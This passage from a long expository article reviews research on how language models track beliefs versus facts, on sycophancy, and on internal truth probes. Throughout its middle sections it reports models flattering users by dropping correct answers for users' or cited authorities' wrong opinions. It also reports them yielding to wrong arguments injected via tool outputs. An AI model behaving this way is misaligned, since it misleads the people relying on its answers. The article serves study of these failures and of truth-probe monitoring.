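| Heads switched off | What James thinks | What is really the case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
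| One "belief" head | 34% | 71% |
| Three "reality" heads | 100% | 21% |

The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. During pre-training, its accuracy rose early on the belief questions and later, more gradually, on the reality questions.

Copying may explain these results more simply than separate heads for belief and reality. The prompt mentions only Los Angeles, so a model can answer the belief question by copying the city it has just read, but must avoid copying to answer the reality question. Switching off the three "reality" heads may simply remove what suppresses copying. Steele and colleagues gave their models two colours to choose from to rule out copying. In that harder test, Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the same family, just repeated the last colour. But if the "belief" head only copied, switching it off should have improved the answers about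 reality, and it didn't.

Amplifying the heads also changed the answers. A small classifier used the model's activations to identify the type of question, and the system then amplified the matching heads. This raised overall accuracy by 15.3 points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, whereas telling the models which kind of answer to give added at most 3.1 points. Amplification made fewer than 2% of the previously correct answers wrong. In one case, the prompt said that the speaker believed hydrogen has atomic number 3 and asked what the speaker thought. The unmodified model gave the true number, 1, the same mistake models make with Nadia. With the belief head amplified, it answered 3.

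### How current the finding is

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the scores in the journal version shouldn't be assumed to hold for today's models. But Nguyen and Salim's results from August 2026 show that newer models can still have the problem. Three of the four models in Qwen 3.5, the newest family they tested, confirmed at most 35% of false beliefs, while the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97%. They tested no closed models from the leading companies.

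Wang and colleagues tested three closed models on what someone believes, after checking that the models knew the relevant facts. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, although all three were almost perfect on what was actually true. These scores are surprisingly low, given that newer models averaged 95% on KaBLE's false third-person beliefs and Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes with Carol's cup. Wang and colleagues used a multiple-choice "stress test" for the closed models, so the wording may account for much of the difference. They also don't give separate scores for "I" and for James, so we can't tell from their results whether these models still do worse when the false belief is the user's own.

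## "I believe the answer is B" and how much it matters whose opinion it is

If a model tells Nadia she doesn't hold a belief she has just stated, it is answering a question about the facts when she asked about herself. Models also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Nadia asks which planet is closest to the Sun, lists Venus as option B and Mercury as option D, and adds, "I believe the answer is B." The correct answer is still D. If a model answers D without that last sentence but B with it, it shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong.

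The question contains no words like "I" or "here" that refer to different things for different speakers, so if the model's answer changes with the speaker, the speaker has changed what the model treats as true. That change is justified only if the speaker's opinion is evidence about the answer.

### Seven models and a wrong opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one version, the model saw only the question. In the other, the question followed a sentence like "I believe the right answer is B", which always named one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

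A model that guessed at random would pick the user's option 25% of the time, so the opinion doesn't cause all of this agreement. Three of the seven models (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) are old base models.

The researchers then had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject. According to the paper, this changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Its detailed results show a larger change for Pythia, from 51.3% with a beginner to 58.5% with an expert, but agreement changed by less than five points in the other models. On average, beginners got as much agreement as experts.

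### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang and colleagues also attributed the opinions to someone else, as in "A researcher in quantum computing … and they believe". The table gives average agreement, calculated from the paper's results for each of the seven models.

| Who holds the wrong opinion | "I believe" | "They believe" |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner | 63% | 43% |
| An intermediate | 61% | 46% |
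| An expert | 62% | 48% |

Every model agreed more often with the user than with the other person, at every level of expertise. The average difference in the table is about 16 points, although the paper's text gives 13.6.

Expertise mattered more in the third person, where Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 24% of a beginner's wrong opinions and 35% of an expert's. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much stronger effect with medical exam questions. They told three models that a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a qualified physician thought a particular wrong option was correct. The student's opinion had almost no effect, but the physician's reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B.

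The opinion came after the question in this experiment, which may have made it more influential. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement by up to 9.9 points.

The models have no obvious reason to give weight to the credentials of a physician the user cites but not to the user's own claim to be a professor. Both are unverified, and the user could have made up either one.

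### When an opinion is evidence

Some agreement is reasonable. A model that gives its answer only a 60% chance of being right should lower that estimate when a competent person disagrees, just as Ivo's teacher should take his mother's word into account. The opinions in these experiments were always wrong, but a model that sees one question at a time can't infer that. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that a model which ignored everything users said would score well on a measure of sycophancy without being trustworthy or useful.

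In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. They asked models how likely it was that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that some behaviour was socially acceptable. Each model gave its estimate under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. A change between the first two conditions may be a response to evidence. But nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is a better judge than the third party, so any further change when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

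The researchers measured each change in log-odds:

change = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the probability before the change and p₂ the probability after it. Suppose Ana shows a model two strangers haggling over a bicycle and asks how likely they are to reach a deal. The model gives a probability of 0.7 with no opinion in the prompt, 0.6 when told that Peter believes they won't, and 0.4 when Ana says "I believe they won't" instead. The log-odds are 0.847, 0.405 and −0.405, so Peter's opinion changes them by −0.44, and replacing Peter with Ana changes them by a further −0.81.

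By Bayes' rule, these numbers mean that the model treats Peter's opinion as about 1.6 times as likely if the deal fails as if it succeeds, and Ana's as 3.5 times as likely. The difference would make sense if Ana knew more about haggling than Peter, but the model has no evidence that she does.

In the experiments, the opinion was always that the outcome would happen, so a positive number means the model moved towards the opinion.

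| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

The user's opinion moved every model further than a third party's did. Comparing the two also changes which models look sycophantic. Relative to no opinion, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini more than Phi-4 (0.40 against 0.29), but a third party's opinion produced most of the same movement in GPT-4o mini.

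The first column is less reliable than the second because the wording changed along with the source. Without an opinion, the prompt began "Suppose we know that the following happens" and gave a piece of evidence. With an opinion, it said that someone believed in the outcome "because" of that evidence. Presenting the evidence as someone's reason for a belief may have weakened it, which could explain the slightly negative numbers for the small Llama models. The third-party and user prompts differed only in who held the belief.

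Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with what Bayes' rule required, given each model's other stated probabilities. The user's opinion usually increased the error if a model had already changed its estimate too much in response to the evidence, and usually reduced it, by accident, if the model had changed its estimate too little. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, partly because a third party's opinion now moved the model by 0.66.

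BASIL's "they believe" prompts provide a similar comparison, though its questions don't have known answers like those in MMLU. If another person's opinion is as reliable as the user's, evidence can't justify the 16-point difference between them.

### The same wrong answer in three chat roles

A model can also encounter opinions outside the user's messages. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) took 400 humanities questions from MMLU that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with a probability above 80%. Three other models each wrote an argument for the same wrong answer. The researchers put these arguments in a user message, in assistant messages, or in the output of a tool the assistant had called.

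The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to give a letter without reasoning first. The table shows how often the model yielded, using its activations just before the letter as a stand-in for its answer. The model counted as yielding if those activations were closer to the ones typical of the wrong answer than to the ones typical of the right answer.

| Voices | User message | Assistant messages | Tool output |
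|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, and a closing line that all agree | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| Three wrong, no closing line | 36% | 70% | 81% |
| Three wrong, one right | 13% | 60% | 77% |
| Two wrong, one right | 5% | 25% | 44% |

The number of voices is the same across each row, so it can't explain the differences between the roles. The model yielded least when the arguments were in a user message. In the experiments above, a user's own opinion is more persuasive than a third party's, but here the user was only passing on other models' arguments.

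Kumarappan and Mujoo also report that a single user who insisted on the wrong answer succeeded 44% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the jury's 76% in the table, because the user was alone and gave no argument, while the jury had three speakers, three arguments and a claim of agreement. Making the user's message as long as the jury's raised the rate only to 45.5%, so length doesn't explain the gap.

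The prompts for each role also differed in wording, not just in role markers. In the tool version, the assistant first said it would consult a panel of models, and the user then asked for an answer "based on their analysis". In the assistant version, each argument began with the name of the model that wrote it, such as Gemma, even though the chat format presented it as the assistant's own message. We therefore can't conclude that Llama accepted these arguments because it treated them as its own.

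Still, the arguments were more effective in assistant messages than in a user message in all four post-trained models tested. The rate rose from 87% to 100% in Mistral 7B, from 15% to 49% in Gemma 2 9B, and from 8% to 43% in Qwen2.5 7B. A company that uses several models together could reduce the risk by including one that argues for a different answer, though this helps only if that answer is right.

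### Following the answer through the layers

To find out when an opinion changes a model's answer, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. After its last layer, a model converts its activations into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The logit lens applies this conversion to the activations of an earlier layer, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For each option x, the researchers calculated a decision score:

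DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

If options A to D have logits of 1, 3, 2 and 5, then D scores 1, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.

Llama 3.1 8B favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's in the first ten of its 32 layers. When the user gave no opinion, the model began to clearly favour the correct answer from about layer 16. When the user gave a wrong opinion, the model began to favour the user's answer at about layer 19, without having strongly favoured the correct answer earlier. At least by this measure, the model didn't first settle on the correct answer and then switch to the user's.

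The researchers also measured how much the opinion changed the model's predictions overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They describe a second stage, after the change in preference, in which this divergence peaks at about layer 23, but elsewhere they put the peak at layer 32, the last one. Their comparison of "I believe" with "they believe" fits layer 32 better, because the divergence was negligible until about layer 24 and highest in the final layer. The divergence was larger for "I believe" than for "they believe".

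The logit lens shows what a layer contains, but not whether the contents affect the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another, as in the experiment with Anna's cup. When Wang and colleagues copied layer 32, the last layer, from a run without an opinion into a run with one, Llama's agreement fell by 36 points. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But the model has nearly finished choosing its answer by that layer, so these swaps can't show where the opinion first affected it.

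### Attention heads that carry the opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated reading the opinion from finding the answer by comparing two ways of making a model change its answer from D to B. Nadia, for example, can say that she believes the answer is B, or give no opinion and swap the labels so that Mercury becomes option B. The model answers B in both cases, but only the first involves an opinion.

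The researchers copied activations from the original question into each of these versions, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore the original answer at layer 17 when the labels had been swapped, but at about layer 12 when an opinion had been added. The opinion therefore affects the model several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves.

A few attention heads in the early layers produce most of this effect. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it, so the model initially agreed with the user in 100% of cases. Patching four heads reduced agreement to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on these questions by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy without an opinion by at most six. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread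 over more heads.

These heads do more than copy a letter. When the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user named it. They seem to carry something like "the option the user meant", which later heads use to find the answer. Copying their output into an unrelated question made the original wrong answer more likely, but only about a fifth as much as copying the later heads' output did.

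"Are you sure?" works differently from a stated opinion because it expresses doubt without proposing an answer. Only four of the ten most important attention heads were the same in both cases, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's first answer. A method that stops a model from adopting users' opinions might therefore not stop it from abandoning its answer when they question it.

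Joswin and colleagues argue that a physician's opinion erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations on prompts without an opinion. When a physician's wrong opinion had changed the model's answer, the probes were right only about 5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But a probe that does worse than chance must be detecting something, and it may have learned to detect the letter the model is about to give. Erasure also doesn't fit one of the paper's own examples, in which Gemma correctly worked out a diabetic patient's test results, then chose the physician's option even though it contradicted those results.

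### Is post-training to blame?

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to post-training, in which people may reward replies that agree with them. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten most important opinion heads in the post-trained Llama were also among the top ten in its base version. The strongest opinion heads had more than twice as much effect after post-training, while the heads that retrieve answers barely changed.

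For this comparison, the researchers had to replace "I believe the answer is B" with "The answer is B" for both models, because "I" has no fixed speaker in a base model. The comparison therefore shows how each model responds to an assertion, but not how post-training changes the effect of the word "I".

Kumarappan and Mujoo found instead that base models yielded at least as often as the post-trained models from the same family in 10 of 12 comparisons. This may be because a base model that has just read three arguments for B can reasonably predict that the text will continue with B, without deferring to anyone. Post-training might reduce this kind of continuation while giving a single opinion more weight. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so they don't show whether this explanation is right. Both do show that the problem exists before post-training.

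### Larger and newer models

The experiments on layers and attention heads all used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested a wider range of models. They gave 14 open models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 4, about 42,000 short-answer factual questions, and expressed right and wrong opinions in 21 ways.

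A correct opinion in the prompt raised every model's accuracy, and a wrong one lowered it. Larger models were better at keeping their correct answers when the user was wrong, although most of this improvement came between one and ten billion parameters. As in the older models, whether users called themselves experts made little difference, changing accuracy by at most 0.02. An opinion from an outside expert had more influence, and a wrong one lowered average accuracy by 0.16. Opinions attributed to ChatGPT had less effect than those from other outside sources, and users who said they weren't very sure had the least influence.

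The largest drop, 0.29, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This figure probably exaggerates the models' sycophancy, because the question is about what "we" think, which the user has just stated. X is therefore arguably the right answer even when it is false. "Do I believe that p?" involves the same distinction between belief and fact. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" wording may change the task.

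Some of their other results look more like a sensible use of evidence. In geography, a wrong opinion overturned 43% of the models' correct answers on the hardest questions but only 11% on the easiest. A model that gives more weight to other people's opinions when its own answer is less likely to be right is roughly following Bayes' rule. But 11% is still a lot, because the easiest questions were ones that all three models used to rate difficulty had answered correctly.

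Much less of this evidence concerns closed models. The small effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 is encouraging, but the model is small and dates from 2025, and BASIL tested it on uncertain judgements instead of facts. None of the figures above come from the leading models of late 2026. Those models usually reason before they answer, whereas most of these experiments asked for an immediate answer. Reasoning may not fully solve the problem. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* argues that it "mitigates (yet masks)" sycophancy.

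## "Paris is in France", "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" and the search for an internal mark of truth

When pressure from Nadia leads a model to answer that Venus is the planet closest to the Sun, the answer doesn't show whether the model's activations still mark Mercury as correct. This is one reason researchers look for a mark of truth inside the model. They usually start with sentences like "Paris is in France", whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker.

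### Subtracting false from true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a very simple method to find a truth direction. They averaged the activations for the true statements in a training set, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average for true statements, μ⁻ is the average for false ones, and θ is the truth direction. In the earlier toy example, the true statements gave (3, 1) and (5, 4), which average (4, 2.5). The false ones gave (1, 3) and (4, 5), which average (2.5, 4). The difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ is (1.5, −1.5), so a statement counts as more true the further its first number exceeds its second. This is the same rule the toy probe used.

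To decide where in the model to measure, Marks and Tegmark asked a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then swapped in activations from "The city of Toronto is in Canada", one token and one layer at a time. The label changed when they swapped activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the answer. They chose the full stop at the end of the statement, because by then the model has processed the whole claim but hasn't started to answer.

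Their best evidence is that probes worked on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and equivalents with "smaller", probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger models tested. Adding the direction θ to the activations of a false statement also made a model more likely to call it true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is as much confidence as the model has in a true statement, the effect was 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, using a direction found from statements about cities and their negations. A direction from an ordinary trained classifier scored only 0.33 on the same data.

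True sentences are often probable, so a probe that seems to detect truth might only be detecting probability. But after "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on statements like this, so the truth probes must have used something more than probability. Surprisingly, adding the direction for probable text to false statements still had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, which the researchers could only partly explain.

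### The trouble with "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt a set of earlier truth probes and tested them on negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The probes correctly classified about 82% of scientific statements like "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37% to 41% of negated versions like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated versions rose to between 53% and 60% when the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies were added to the training data.

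A probe that does worse than chance must have learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this could be how closely the words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Training on statements together with their negations makes association useless for telling true from false, and it improved their probes.

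In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the problem also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. It misclassified nearly every negated statement up to about layer 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain the failures of 2023, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers, though they used an older model and more complex probes.

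Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that applies even if probes get better at handling "not". Researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and such statements are usually widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed", or even "believed by person X", could score as well as one that detected truth alone. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from common belief.

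Doing without labels doesn't solve this problem. One method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe measures truth. But the same holds for any property that a statement either has or lacks:

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, the probes mostly learned which sentence of each pair contained the negation. The probes distinguished true sentences from false ones with only 50% to 57% accuracy.

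### The same facts in Yoda's word order

A mark of truth should also persist when the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score couldn't be due to a probe having seen only unaltered sentences.

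The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on a set of simple, unaltered statements. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered the score, and the drop was larger when the altered text looked less like ordinary text. Translation also lowered it sharply, although the translations were no less predictable to the model than the originals. The decline was about as steep for facts the model got right in a normal test.

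Negation did not make their more complex probe less accurate. This suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how they trained their probes, and that the model's activations did separate true negated statements from false ones.

The other results may make models look more fragile than they are. Haller and colleagues measured activations at the end of each statement, but in an oddly ordered sentence the model might represent truth at a different token. Typos and machine translation can also change a sentence's meaning. Ordinary paraphrases would be a fairer test, but they left these out because it is hard to produce many that are unusual and keep the same meaning.

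Checking some claims also takes more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues found that a model's activations separate true sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", from false ones in later layers than they do for facts about cities. Their probes for simple facts worked much less well on claims that take several steps to check.

### General and specialized truth directions

It might seem that a model must have either one truth direction or several unrelated ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that it has general and specialized directions at the same time. They tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement:

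- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water
- logical inferences
- facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- descriptions of ethical behaviour, such as "I told the jury the correct information", which count as true if most people would approve

A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But such probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic answers.

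The probes did equally badly on statements that came after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues counted a true statement here as a lie because the user had asked for falsehoods, which is a debatable use of the word. A probe that still detected plain factual truth would have scored near 0 with these reversed labels. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction to pretend disrupted what the probe was measuring.

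A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. So a general direction exists, even though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. After removing the general directions from the activations, the researchers still found others that separated true from false statements of one kind but were nearly useless for the others.

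The specialized directions had more influence on the model's answers. In a smaller Llama model, adjusting the activations along most of the specialized directions slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions over wrong ones, while adjusting them along the general direction slightly favoured the wrong ones. A direction that is good for detecting truth may therefore be poor for making a model more truthful.

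Post-training also rearranges the directions. Probes trained on the first four kinds of statement scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic answers in base models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But in most of Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparisons, base models gave in to wrong arguments at least as often as post-trained ones, so the change in directions need not mean a change in behaviour.

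### Predicting where a probe will work

If two probes have similar directions, each should work on the other's statements. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Ying and colleagues found that this predicted results only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56, meaning that it accounted for 56% of the variation in the probes' scores. A modified version reached 0.98:

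similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' lists of weights, and Σ is a table of how much each number in the activations varies across the test statements and how the numbers vary together. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose the activations consist of two unrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. One probe has the weights (1, 5) and the other (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25) / 26, or about −0.92, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Weighting each term by its variance gives (100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. The second number hardly varies, so both probes rank the statements almost entirely by the first number.

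The formula's success is less surprising given that it computes exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One probe learned from the same kind of statement and classifies the test statements almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores agree with the first probe's must also do well. The formula therefore can't predict how a probe will do on a new kind of statement until someone has labeled enough examples of that kind to train a second probe.

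### When the conversation continues

A chat adds text before and after a statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 true and false statements into short, prewritten chats that ended with the assistant making the statement. In two 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on the bare statements worked well on these chats but poorly when the conversation continued a little longer after the statement. Probes trained on the short chats also failed on the longer ones.

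The results improved greatly when every chat ended with the same request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. A request to count the letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from the shared ending and the rest from directing the model back to the question of truth. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes its truth direction. The probe reads only the end of the text. If the chat has moved on to another subject by then, the model may have little use for information about whether an earlier statement was true.

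Ichmoukhamedov and Martens adjusted the activations so that they averaged zero within each chat format. This was reasonable for comparing directions, but their probe couldn't classify a single new conversation without the average for its format. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar shift between raw text and chats. A probe trained on raw text separated true from false statements almost as well in a chat format, but its scores had a different zero point.

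Earlier text can also give a model good reason to change its assessment. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used descriptions of pictures, where "Four children are playing in some water" makes it likely that "The children are wet" is true. Probes responded to such information, but they often also responded to text that should have made no difference. The researchers distinguish two ways a model could use an earlier statement, which in a chat might be something Nadia said. The model could assume that the statement is true, or it could rely on its own estimate of whether it is.

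Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the truth direction for a claim with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest to each other in the middle layers, but they were never identical. Adding the passage usually moved true and false answers further apart. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, in some conversations, whether a claim is classified as true or false along such a direction can reverse.

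### What makes a sentence about Holmes true

The truth of "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" doesn't depend on the speaker either, but Holmes never existed, so he never lived anywhere. Yet "Baker Street" is the right answer in a quiz. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in his 1978 article *Truth in Fiction*. People who say this sentence usually leave out the words "In the Sherlock Holmes stories", and the sentence is true once those words are restored.

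The silent words also explain why people can't freely combine facts about Holmes with facts about London. Lewis noted that the only building at 221B Baker Street, Holmes's address in the stories, was a bank. It doesn't follow that Holmes lived in a bank, because the bank isn't part of the stories.

Something can be true in a story without being stated. In the Holmes stories, for example, he has only two nostrils, whether or not any story mentions it. Lewis first proposed considering the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and picking those most like our own. Holmes has two nostrils in those worlds because people do in ours.

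This has an odd result for "The Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell rope to reach its victim. Lewis cites an argument that a snake of that species couldn't climb a rope. If so, the worlds most like ours are ones in which the snake got there some other way and Holmes was wrong. Lewis offered an alternative that relies on what people generally believed when the author wrote the story, so Holmes can be right if nobody knew then that the snake couldn't climb a rope.

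The sentence about Baker Street is true if it is about the stories and false if it is about Victorian London, so researchers who use it to train a probe must decide which reading to label. Ying and colleagues labeled facts within stories as true, and probes trained on real facts mostly gave the same labels. The models' activations therefore seem to distinguish true from false much the same way in stories as in the real world. Word association could explain part of this, since "Frodo" and "Mordor" often occur together.

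### Gotham City and Norminsk

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, instead labeled fictional statements as neither true nor false. They compared two kinds in 16 models. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Others used invented names that no model could have seen in training, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

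The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled one kind of statement as true, trained the probe again and counted how many classifications changed. As a control, they did the same with random numbers that resembled activations. The table gives the percentage of classifications that changed, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Relabeled as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
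|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Well-known fiction | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Random numbers | 3% | 4% | 7% |

The model's activations were the same throughout, so these changes are only in the probe's boundary, not in what the model treats as true.

Invented claims may have had more effect because of their position in activation space. For cities, their average distance from the true statements was 0.58, only slightly more than the 0.40 for false statements, while fiction was much further away at 2.28. A probe can count a distant group as true without moving its boundary much near the other statements, but to count claims about Norminsk as true, it has to redraw the boundary where true and false statements lie close together.

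The data included more invented claims than fictional ones, which could also have increased the effect of the invented claims. In medicine, however, the numbers were similar (1,000 invented and 804 fictional), and the invented claims still changed ten times as many classifications. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than wording. Models are trained on many stories and comics that mention Gotham City, but on nothing about Norminsk.

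Ying and colleagues compared true statements about stories only with false statements about stories, so their probes could work on both fiction and fact even though the two lie far apart. Statements about stories can be far from ordinary facts as a group while the direction from false to true is the same in both. A probe could then separate "Frodo went to Mordor" from "Frodo went to Paris" without showing whether the model treats Frodo as real.

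### What a probe would have to do for the Lamborghini

"I drive an orange Lamborghini" is harder than any of these sentences because the result should depend on who says it. Suppose a prompt says that Nadia drives an orange Lamborghini and Omar drives a grey Fiat. Each of them then says both "I drive an orange Lamborghini" and "I drive a grey Fiat".

| Speaker | "I drive an orange Lamborghini" | "I drive a grey Fiat" |
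|---|---|---|
| Nadia | true | false |
| Omar | false | true |

A probe that responded only to the car, or only to the speaker, would get half of these four sentences right. To get all four right, it would have to detect whether the speaker and the car match. Researchers could train it on facts like "Paris is in France" and test it on these sentences without further training, to make sure it hadn't just learned the answers to this puzzle. They would also need third-person versions, such as "Omar drives a grey Fiat", to find out whether any errors came from the word "I" or from the facts in the prompt.

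The model has some of the information such a probe would need. Li and colleagues found that some models' activations differed depending on whether a message came from the assistant or the user. In Qwen3.8-27B, this difference was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, so it could still be present at the full stop, where many truth probes read the activations.

But a difference between speakers isn't enough if it is the same for every sentence. Li and colleagues describe the activations for an assistant message as roughly those for its content plus an offset, u. If u is constant, moving any sentence from a user message to an assistant message changes the score of a probe with weights w by w · u. If w · u is −2, for example, the score of the Lamborghini sentence falls by 2 when the assistant says it instead of Nadia, but so does the score of "Paris is in France". A useful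 probe would need the score to fall for the Lamborghini, rise for "I am a language model" and stay the same for Paris. For that, the model would have to combine the speaker with the content before the layer the probe reads.

Nobody seems to have published a test of truth probes on first-person sentences with varying speakers. Li and colleagues studied who had written a message, not whether it was true. Šekrst varied the setting of statements like "I am conscious", but studied what the models wrote rather than their activations. Ying and colleagues' sentence about the jury contains "I", but its label depends on whether the behaviour is ethical, not on whether a particular speaker told the jury the truth.

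Two other studies come close. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that probes could detect both what a character in a story believes and what is actually true, though they were generally better at detecting what is true. This shows that a probe can follow someone else's point of view, at least in third-person stories. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer to a question and applied it again after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed the answer that the model kept. The experiment varied the user's reply, but the questions had short factual answers that don't depend on who gives them.

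Statements by Corso, the narrator of Nadia's novel, would need a separate test. If he says that he drives an orange Lamborghini, and in the novel he does, his sentence is true on Lewis's reading, but it isn't true of anyone in the real world. Researchers would have to decide whether to label the sentence true or false before they could say whether the probe was right.

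## Darwin on the luminiferous aether and whether playing a speaker changes what the model holds true

Charles Darwin is an easier speaker to study than Corso, because historians know much about what he believed. A model playing Darwin in 1882 may say that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Physicists then thought this invisible substance filled space, but later physicists abandoned the idea. The claim about the aether has no indexicals, so it is the same false claim whether Darwin or the assistant makes it. The model could write the claim while still treating it as false, as an actor would, or playing Darwin could change what the model treats as true.

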